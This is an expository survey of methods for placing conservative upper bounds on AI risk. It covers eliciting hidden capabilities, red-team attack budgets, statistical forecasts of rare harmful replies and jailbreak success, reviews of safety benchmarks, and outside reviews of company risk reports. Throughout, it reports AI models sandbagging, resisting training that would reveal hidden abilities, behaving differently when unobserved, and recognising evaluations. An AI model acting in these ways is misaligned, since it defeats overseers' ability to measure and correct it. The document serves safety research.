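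Training a model on a few correct answers usually recovered most of the hidden ability, though multiple-choice questions needed hundreds. Training on a weaker model's answers recovered less. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without showing the model any, was less reliable and failed if the model hardly ever gave a good answer by itself. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) tested adding small random changes to a model's weights, which requires no correct answers. This raised the scores of models that were hiding an ability, but by inconsistent amounts.

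The researchers in these studies knew which models had hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) instead reports a blind test. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and a second team tried to identify those two. Using mainly transcripts and varied prompts, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was one of the two that hid abilities. It also suspected a harmless small model that the first team had padded to look larger.

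Training on a single correct answer from the same test recovered the full ability of both models that were hiding it, although the second team ran out of time to try this on one of them during the game. Training on a different test did not always work, because one model hid its ability only on hacking tasks. Harmless models also sometimes improved after training, which made it hard to identify the ones hiding their ability.

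Those false alarms are much less of a problem for an upper bound, because overestimating a dangerous ability errs on the side of caution. An evaluator can use the score after training as the bound, whether or not the model was hiding anything. That score may be too high. In a game of noughts and crosses, for example, the opponent always played the same way, so training on one good game taught the models which moves to repeat.

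*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of recovering sandbagged capability on the same models. When a prompt told a model to underperform, training on correct answers recovered a great deal of capability, while the effect of changing the prompt varied widely between models. On password-locked models, however, training and random noise recovered little, and showing the model examples in the prompt or writing the start of its answer recovered much more. The paper's own method, which did well in both cases, adjusts components whose activity becomes less closely tied to that of related components when the model underperforms.

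The poor result for training seems to contradict the 2024 study. This may be because Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice tests and few examples, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed many examples for multiple-choice questions. No single method was best on every control, so a cautious evaluator should try several and keep the highest score. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning failed on models built to resist it, while training on examples quickly recovered the hidden ability.

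Models locked deliberately as controls can be easier to unlock than a model that hides an ability for its own reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. Taylor and colleagues warn that their own models may also have been unusually easy to unlock. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that models with planted flaws should show the flaw reliably, keep their general abilities, and produce text and internal activity that look natural. Its comparison of earlier work shows that most studies had reported only the first of these. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that outsiders can build such models to audit a company's own safety methods, which would stop the company from preparing for flaws it had planted itself.

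The number of controls matters too. A method that recovers the hidden ability of two models out of two could still work only 22% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a method works at least 90% of the time, evaluators would need 29 successes on 29 independent controls.

Standard safety benchmarks can fail this kind of check. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) describes models trained to behave differently depending on whether anyone is overseeing them. The researchers ran 13 benchmarks on these models, and the scores for truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals did not change for any of the three underlying models. The score on a test of honesty under pressure got worse for one of the three. Good scores for truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals are therefore no evidence that a model behaves the same way without oversight.

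### Choosing settings for a stated attacker

Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to start from the decision the test will inform, then describe the threat and agree on a threshold before testing begins. Without that agreement, a company could try different budgets and judges until the score fell below the threshold.

The testers might assume that the amateur who has one evening to get a scam email out of the assistant can send at most 50 messages. They would give every goal at least 50 attempts with each attack that the amateur could use, and count the goal as achieved if any attempt succeeded. They would use the released product's system message, sampling settings and filters. If users can change the temperature, the testers would cover the whole range and count successes at any setting. These choices all raise the estimate for this attacker. The testers also have to read the flagged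 responses, because a judge's false alarms add up over many attempts and could otherwise make the bound too loose to be useful.

The same test would not be conservative for a criminal group that sends 10,000 messages from stolen accounts. A large budget is also not always the best choice for comparing two versions of a system. Suppose one version gives a harmful reply to any request 1% of the time and the next version does so 5% of the time. With one attempt per request, the success rate rises fivefold, but with 500 attempts both versions have success rates above 99%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, which would show both the difference between versions and the risk from a persistent attacker.

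An attacker's capability matters as well as the number of attempts. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues, like Clymer and colleagues, that a red team must be at least as capable as the people it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might use a model. To test for abilities a model may be hiding, evaluators use a version of the model trained to do its best. That version may still underperform if the model can do better than the people who write its training examples, so Redwood Research allows for a safety margin.

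No red team can match everything that the research community will discover over several years. Redwood Research recommends testing again as methods improve, so that each test has to cover only the period until the next one. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can restrict it if a later test goes badly. Once the developer publishes the weights, the first test has to cover every attack invented afterwards.

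## Forecasts of rare failures, checked on larger samples

Even if nobody invents a new attack after release, users will send a model far more requests than any test contains. By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 prompts with no failures is still consistent with about 3,000 failures in a million requests. Researchers try to improve on this bound by forecasting from how close each prompt came to producing a failure, which a count of failures leaves out. They can then check the forecast by running a much larger test.

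### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply to that prompt shows the behavior being tested for. This probability can be above zero even if every reply in the test was a refusal. A larger sample of prompts is more likely to include an unusually effective one, so the highest p tends to rise with sample size, and the paper's method predicts how fast.

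The first step converts each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

where log is the natural logarithm. A higher p gives a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel, for which the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

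log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and substituting this into the line gives −log n = a·Q(n) + b, so

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The paper prints log n − b in this formula, which does not follow from its previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the correct sign.

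Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.001 and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.01. Then −log p is 6.91 at the first point and 4.61 at the second, so it falls by a factor of 1.5 when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If a straight line in ψ is drawn through these two points, −log p falls by the same factor at every further tenfold step, to 3.07 at one prompt in 10,000 and 2.05 at one in 100,000. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.046 and 0.13. In the formula, a is −5.68 and b is −15.58. With the misprinted sign, the one-in-100 prompt would get a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.001.

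The same line gives two other forecasts. The first is the fraction of prompts above a chosen threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 47 million would succeed more than half the time. The second is the chance of at least one harmful reply when users send each of n prompts once, which can be high even if no single prompt is very effective.

### How close the forecasts came

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. A version of Claude trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 prompts for each. For most experiments, the researchers measured the probability that a model would answer with one particular harmful sentence, or with a keyword in it, because they could compute this exactly in a single pass through the model. They treated small groups of prompts as the test and much larger groups as the deployment. For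 comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test (the log-normal baseline) instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Average error of the straight line | Average error of the log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the most effective prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the most effective of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all settings for this forecast, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

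A smaller experiment came closer to measuring real harm. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked whether each reply contained a keyword. The forecast correctly predicted 75% of the cases in which a deployment prompt succeeded more than half the time but no test prompt did.

### From a forecast to a conservative bound

The straight-line forecasts for the most effective prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. A 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, so these forecasts are better read as best guesses with some tendency to be too high.

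Schwarzer and Niekum explain part of that tendency. The usual fitting procedure assumes that one prompt in m + 1 exceeds the highest of m test scores. On the logarithmic scale of the fit, the true fraction is smaller on average, so the fitted line is too steep and the forecast tends to be too high. The size of this error depends on how many points the line uses, how far it extends and the shape of the tail, so Schwarzer and Niekum warn against treating the error as a safety margin.

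Evaluators could calculate a margin from past forecasts whose outcomes they know. Each forecast's shortfall is the true score minus the forecast score. If a new forecast is similar enough to 19 past ones that each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest shortfall, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the new one does. Adding the largest past shortfall to the new forecast therefore gives a 95% upper bound. Jones and colleagues' 19 substances would be just enough, counting each substance once because forecasts for the same substance reuse many of the same prompts.

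Suppose the largest shortfall was 0.41 on the ψ scale. Adding it to the forecast divides −log p by 1.5, which turns the 13% in the example into a bound of about 26%. Real margins may have to be much larger. With 1,000 test prompts and 90,000 deployment prompts, the average error was 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of 16, and multiplying 13% by 16 gives more than 100%. That average includes overestimates, and many of the forecasts behind it concerned far smaller probabilities, so a useful margin has to be based on shortfalls at a similar level of risk instead.

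### When the test lacks a kind of prompt

A straight line can fit every prompt in the test well and still miss the prompts that matter most. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 belongs to a rare kind that succeeds 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has an 82% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about 20. The forecast of 13% would then be far too low, even though the testers sampled from the right population.

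Schwarzer and Niekum separate this error from random noise in the highest test scores and from curvature in the tail, which can make the forecast too high or too low. They also tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The score was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the result for 2,050 others.

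The researchers then built a game in which prompts try to make a model reveal a password. Only 0.32% of the prompts carried an optimised attack, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained some. Correcting the forecasts with a formula fitted to earlier errors reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. The correction was meant to improve accuracy, not to give a conservative bound, but the result shows how little one can learn about rare prompts from common ones. A margin based on past shortfalls would account for these attacks only if past deployments had contained similar attacks that the tests had missed.

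Schwarzer and Niekum prefer to change the model. They fine-tuned it so that its highest scores would lie on the line, which cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks far less likely. Training on a risk score can make the score less meaningful, because a model might learn to leak the password later in its reply, in text the score doesn't cover. The researchers checked for this by sampling thousands of longer replies from another model trained the same way and found no leaks.

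### Sampling harmful replies more efficiently

To estimate the probability of any harmful reply, rather than of one particular sentence, testers normally have to sample many replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* shows how much a single reply can miss, using 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks, on five open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but to 74.0% at least once in 10,000 random replies. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from the judge wrongly marking harmless replies as harmful, since these errors add up over so many replies.

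If a harmful reply appears once in 10,000 samples, testers need about 100,000 samples to see ten of them. The researchers reduce this cost with importance sampling. They sample from an altered model that produces harmful replies more often, then weight each reply to correct for the alteration. If the original model gives reply x with probability P(x) and the altered one with probability R(x), the estimate from k samples is

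(1/k) Σ [P(xᵢ)/R(xᵢ)]·h(xᵢ),

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. Suppose the only harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 5 under the altered one. It will appear about 100 times in 500 samples, and each appearance counts as 1/2,000, so the estimate is again 1 in 10,000.

The researchers build the altered model by adjusting the original model's internal activity so that it refuses less often. They use a small set of requests to choose the strength of the adjustment, because too strong a change makes the weights erratic. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to produce matching estimates, and it could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

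The check is weakest for the rarest harms. The reference estimates used 10,000 plain samples per request, and the comparison left out requests for which none of those samples was harmful. A request with a true 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response would be left out 37% of the time. The paper also reports an estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request, which is too low for any feasible amount of plain sampling to confirm.

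Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but nearly every individual estimate can be too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call the cause under-coverage, which means that the altered model rarely gives some of the harmful replies that the original can give. Suppose half of a total risk of 1 in 10,000 comes from a kind of reply that the altered model produces once in a million samples. A run of 500 samples will almost always miss this kind of reply, and the estimate will be half the true risk. In about one run in 2,000, the reply will appear and raise the estimate to around 10%. These rare overestimates make the average correct, but they don't help an evaluator who runs the test once.

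Yang and colleagues train the altered model's weights to make a chosen event more likely, so they don't need examples of the event to start. They checked the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could measure independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, such as the appearance of a particular token, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged over events this rare. An evaluator could use that factor as a margin for similar events, but it may not apply to harmful advice, which can take many more forms than a single token.

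*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original, unaltered model. The method pauses generation at several points, copies the partial replies that look most likely to become harmful, and drops some of the others. Suppose 2 of 100 partial replies look dangerous. The method might continue 50 copies of those, which share a weight of 2%, and 50 of the rest, which share 98%. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful replies. It is also correct on average, and testers can reuse the same samples if they change their definition of harm. But the method can only copy a dangerous beginning that has already appeared, so a single run can still miss a rare kind of failure.

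*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also shows why a precise risk estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk of another. A language model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat a refusal. For a subset of 100 requests, the researchers took the rewording with the highest estimated risk and sampled 100 new replies to it. The share of requests that produced harmful output from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 11% in the original wording to 61% in the selected rewording. The new samples rule out that these rewordings' risk estimates were high only by chance.

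The researchers then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, which they called "unseen queries". But the 30% included, on average, seven or eight rewordings of every request in the 70%, so the accurate result doesn't show that the method works on new requests. They also used only the distribution of risks already in the test, without extending its tail as Jones and colleagues do, so their forecast assigns zero probability to any prompt more dangerous than the worst one tested.

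### Forecasting many attempts at the same goal

An attacker can also keep trying the same goal. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use 100 attempts per goal to forecast the success rate after 1,000. The obvious method applies the formula for repeated attempts to each goal's observed success rate. This method tends to forecast too low a rate because it treats every goal without a success as impossible. If a goal has a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, there is a 61% chance that all 100 attempts fail, but less than a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

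Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, assumes that the chance per attempt varies between goals according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average share of goals that survive N attempts is then

Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, this share is proportional to N^(−α). The testers estimate α from the number of successes on each goal, then extrapolate from the attack success rate (ASR) they observed after n attempts:

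1 − ASR(N) ≈ [1 − ASR(n)]·(n/N)^α.

Suppose attacks on 75% of goals succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.37, as in one of the paper's fits. The surviving 25% shrinks by a factor of 0.43 to about 11%, so the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 89%. A small α means that many goals have a chance close to zero and the success rate rises slowly. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse.)

The tests of SABER covered 159 goals from HarmBench, with three attacks, two models and two judges. The true rates came from 10,000 real attempts on each goal. SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. With a budget of about 800 attempts, its error was smaller with 10 attempts on each of 80 goals than with 20 on each of 40 or 5 on each of 159.

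The remaining errors tend to be in the dangerous direction, understating risk. SABER's average forecast was too low in 9 of the 12 combinations, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency. In the worst case, it forecast 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. An earlier method in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which extended a power law fitted to the success rate, also forecast rates that were too low for many models.

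Feng and colleagues' confidence interval covers only uncertainty in α, not random variation in the observed rate after n attempts or the possibility that the beta distribution is wrong. The beta distribution passed their test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that it could not fit a mixture of goals that nearly always succeed and goals that rarely do, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow a clean power law.

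Some goals may be impossible however often an attacker tries. SABER can allow for a share of such goals, which lowers the forecast for large N. But after a hundred failures, an evaluator can't tell an impossible goal from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, so a cautious evaluator would leave this allowance out. The evaluator could again use past shortfalls to set a margin for the other errors. The largest of the 12 was 6.1 points. If the combinations were independent and similar to the new case, a new shortfall would have a 1 in 13 chance of exceeding it. But the combinations share goals and models, so the real protection is probably weaker.

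### Conditions that the larger samples do not test

In their main tests, all these methods assume that prompts or attempts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew test prompts only from the mildest group in their password game and deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the original forecast more than quadrupled. Jones and colleagues suggest taking representative prompts from past traffic or a small trial release, but did not test what happens when users change their behaviour. Their deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of requests extends well beyond what they checked.

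The attackers in these experiments do not learn from the model's replies. SABER's thousand attempts are independent, but a real attacker can study each refusal and improve the next message. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search often succeeded within about a hundred queries where a fixed attack had failed. A forecast for a thousand independent attempts is therefore not an upper bound for a thousand adaptive ones.

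Errors in measuring harm also carry over into each forecast. The probability of one fixed sentence understates the risk because it leaves out every other way of giving the same dangerous advice. A keyword search can overstate the risk by counting refusals that mention the keyword. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, changing the judge moved the measured success rate after 1,000 attempts by up to 9.6 percentage points, almost six times SABER's average error.

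## Reviews of published evaluations and cases from real release decisions

Most published evaluations don't try to forecast risk or set an upper bound on it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) depend mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Benchmarks typically report this share as a single figure without a confidence interval. In a few release decisions, companies and outside reviewers have tried to establish how dangerous a model could be at worst, but they relied more on judgement than on statistics.

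### What 210 benchmarks measure

Yu and colleagues collected AI safety benchmarks, defining AI safety broadly as any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They coded each benchmark by hand for the kinds of risk it tests for, how it measures them and how its scores relate to real-world harm. They warn that their counts show trends and are not precise. The counts also weight every benchmark equally, including those that no developer uses, so the 79% does not describe the evidence behind actual releases.

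Evaluators can use the Clopper-Pearson method to calculate an upper bound from pass-or-fail results, and it works well for a single, narrowly defined harm. But when one score covers harms of very different severity, a model that insults people in 2% of its responses gets the same score as one that gives usable weapons advice in 2%. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels they use.

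Other findings are more worrying for anyone who wants an upper bound. About 89% of the benchmarks use fixed data, so they miss attackers who adapt, and 68% test single exchanges, so they miss attackers who build up to a request over several messages. Most (81%) test only for known types of harm, with triggers chosen in advance. Nearly all include some acknowledgment of uncertainty, but usually as a disclaimer, without an estimate of how much to add to the score. Developers' own documents are no better, since Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts in nine of them.

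Yu and colleagues suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on deployment risk and multiplying it by a safety factor, as engineers do when they design a bridge for more than its expected load. This is a reasonable default, but a judge that raises many false alarms can push the measured failure rate above the true risk. A safety factor also has no effect when the benchmark records no failures, since any multiple of zero is zero, so evaluators should multiply the upper confidence bound on the failure rate instead.

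### From a score to a number of harms

Refusal rates treat all kinds of request as equally common, although real users make some requests far more often than others. Yu and colleagues correct for this with a simple formula:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that are of this kind.

They apply it to an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from a public benchmark and the mix of requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column of the table follows from their formula.

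| Kind of request | Not refused in the test | Share of real queries | Answered requests per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

The refusal rates differ by less than a factor of ten, but the calibrated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. The paper reports about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but these figures don't follow from its inputs and reverse the order of the two categories.

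The result is an average over ordinary use, and it assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as benchmark requests of the same kind. It can also make a rare but severe danger look negligible. If one user in a million asks for help with a biological weapon and the model always complies, the calibrated frequency is one in a million, by far the lowest in the table. The formula therefore also needs a measure of severity.

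In a second example, Yu and colleagues estimate a platform's yearly liability for copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply five factors: the benchmark failure rate (0.6%), the share of queries that are relevant attacks (1%), the chance that a violation leads to legal action (0.2%), the number of queries a year (3.6 million) and the damages per case ($31,591). The product is about $13,600, which they round to $10,000 and describe as illustrative.

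At least two of these inputs are biased, in opposite directions. The 1% covers all jailbreak attempts, including those unrelated to copyright, so it is too high. The damages figure seems to be an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives a typical award. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few very large awards can make much higher. If awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that the paper implies, the ordinary average is about $400,000 and the estimated liability rises to about $175,000.

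Even without these biases, multiplying five best guesses gives another best guess, not an upper bound. If all five factors were three times as high as estimated, the product would be 3⁵ = 243 times as high, or $3.3 million, but that would be an unlucky coincidence. If the errors are independent and log-normal, and each factor has a 5% chance of being more than three times its estimate, the product has a 5% chance of being more than 3^√5, or about 12, times its estimate. The bound is then about $160,000. Evaluators who want to use this lower figure have to show that the errors are independent.

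The paper's third example estimates how often chatbots give American teenagers inadequate answers about mental health. For conversations about suicide attempts, the estimated burden of potential harm is 14 times as high for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol as for Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5. This is mainly because the OpenAI model has more users, and the published figures imply that its burden per conversation is about a third lower. A regulator deciding which chatbot to examine first may care about the total, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the rate per conversation. Both estimates depend on an automated judge that agreed exactly with an expert on 77% of 30 responses.

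### Safety margins in the EU's code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, makes safety margins part of the release decision. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, signatories agree to define in advance how much of each major risk they would accept, and to include a margin when they compare a model with that limit.

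The margin must suit the risk and allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the assessment is flawed, or that people get around the safeguards. One flaw the Code names is under-elicitation, in which testers fail to bring out a model's full capabilities. To reduce it, companies have to use state-of-the-art methods and at least match the efforts that realistic attackers could make, for example by fine-tuning the model or giving it better tools.

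The Code doesn't set a size for the margin, understandably, since no single number would suit both cyberattacks and biological weapons. But this lets a company formally satisfy the rule with a margin it never justifies. Under a more useful clause, companies should consider how accurate similar assessments have been. A company could then base its margin on how far past assessments fell short, as with forecasts of rare failures, but it would need many of them, and shortfalls for older models may be a poor guide to newer ones.

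### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

This problem was unusually hard for OpenAI when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, so a test of the released version would be weak evidence of what people could eventually do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss themselves to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method they call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

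For biology, OpenAI's researchers collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on them, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden data. They then compared the retrained model with other open models and with OpenAI's o3, which was available only through the company's servers. The retrained model did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" threshold for both dangers. In biology, it may have been slightly better than existing open models. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

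OpenAI's estimate is cautious because its researchers had more skill and computing power than most people who might misuse the model. OpenAI added no numerical margin. As with any red team, the researchers' result is an upper bound only if no outsider can do better. That is plausible for amateurs in 2025, but because the weights are public, it also has to hold for people using later training methods.

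The comparison with o3 also assumes that OpenAI measured o3's capabilities correctly. If OpenAI underestimated o3, it could also have placed gpt-oss on the wrong side of the threshold. And even if gpt-oss is less capable than o3, it isn't necessarily less risky, because OpenAI can monitor o3's users and block their accounts. Malicious fine-tuning gives an upper bound on a model's capabilities, but risk also depends on who uses the model and what obstacles they face.

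### Tests that a model outgrows

A test can put an upper bound on a model's ability only if the model fails some of it. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran the model on 38 of its own hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on its capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR could not establish a bound because it had too few tasks that were hard enough.

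METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the trend in earlier models, a small amount of information from Anthropic and some weaknesses in the model's work. For example, Mythos 5 sometimes misunderstood subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. These are good reasons for a best guess, but they don't give a margin, because a trend predicts only roughly where the next model will be and an upper bound should guard against a model that departs from the trend.

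Companies can also act cautiously when they have no upper bound. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In effect, these companies assumed the models had this ability until they could show otherwise. That avoids underestimating the ability, but safety then depends on the safeguards, so the companies need an upper bound on how often those fail. The experiments with adaptive attacks showed that this bound is at least as hard to get as a bound on the ability.

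### Outside reviews of a company's own estimate

Anthropic publishes reports that argue for an overall level of risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend. It put the risk that such actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but noted that the evidence could still support a rating of very low.

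Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reaches this rating through a chain of claims, each with a likelihood in words. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. The report supports this claim with four arguments, and states how likely such misalignment is according to each: experience with earlier models ("unlikely"), experiments with training processes designed to produce it ("somewhat unlikely"), the training that the models actually received ("somewhat unlikely"), and tests of the models themselves ("unlikely").

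Whether four such arguments add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that someone who started at 50% would reach these figures from each argument alone. If the arguments are independent, multiplying the odds gives

0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018,

or a probability of just under 2%. If they all rest on the same evidence, the probability stays near 20%. The real arguments are somewhere in between. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would weaken at least two of them at once, because both the record of earlier models and the tests of the current ones depend on observed behaviour.

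Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

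Their doubt about detection matters because dangerous models may often get low-risk ratings too. If a method would rate a safe model as low-risk 95% of the time and a dangerous one as low-risk 80% of the time, a low rating would lower an initial 50% probability of danger only to 46%. (These percentages are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.) An argument from limited capabilities also stops holding as capabilities grow, so it can support releasing one model without supporting the release of its successor.

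Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

An earlier review shows how small choices can shift the evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. The case relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

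Suppose a company asks 20 staff whether a model could replace a researcher, and 19 say no and one doesn't answer. Counting the missing answer as "no" gives an upper bound of 14% on the share of such staff who would say yes. A cautious analyst would count it as "yes", which gives 22%. Neither number is a bound on the risk, since the staff could all be wrong in the same direction.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A correct conclusion therefore doesn't show that the method behind it is sound, and a company that judges its methods by whether disaster followed would discover a flaw only after a disaster.

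By November 2026, the margin seemed to be shrinking. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. This threshold provides a safety margin because it is supposed to trigger action before a model becomes dangerous, and part of that margin is lost if the company can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

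METR had much more access this time for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of what it could not discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

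### Models that recognise a test

All these bounds depend on the model behaving in a test much as it would in use, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

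A short calculation shows what this could do to a bound. Let s be the share of tests in which the model suspects a test, and let r be the measured rate of harm. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious, so all the measured harm comes from the other tests. The rate of harm without suspicion is then at most

r / (1 − s).

With s at 96%, that is 25 times the measured rate. When a test has no failures, evaluators can leave out the runs in which the model was suspicious. If 1,000 independent runs produce no harm, the usual upper bound is 0.3%. At the same s, only 40 runs would remain, and the upper bound would be 7.2%.

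These are worst-case figures, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it normally would. But testers can count only the suspicion that a model reveals. If it recognised the other 4% of tests without showing it, none of the runs would be informative. The unsuspicious runs may also be unusual, for example because the scenarios were simpler, so they can't be treated as a random sample of real use.

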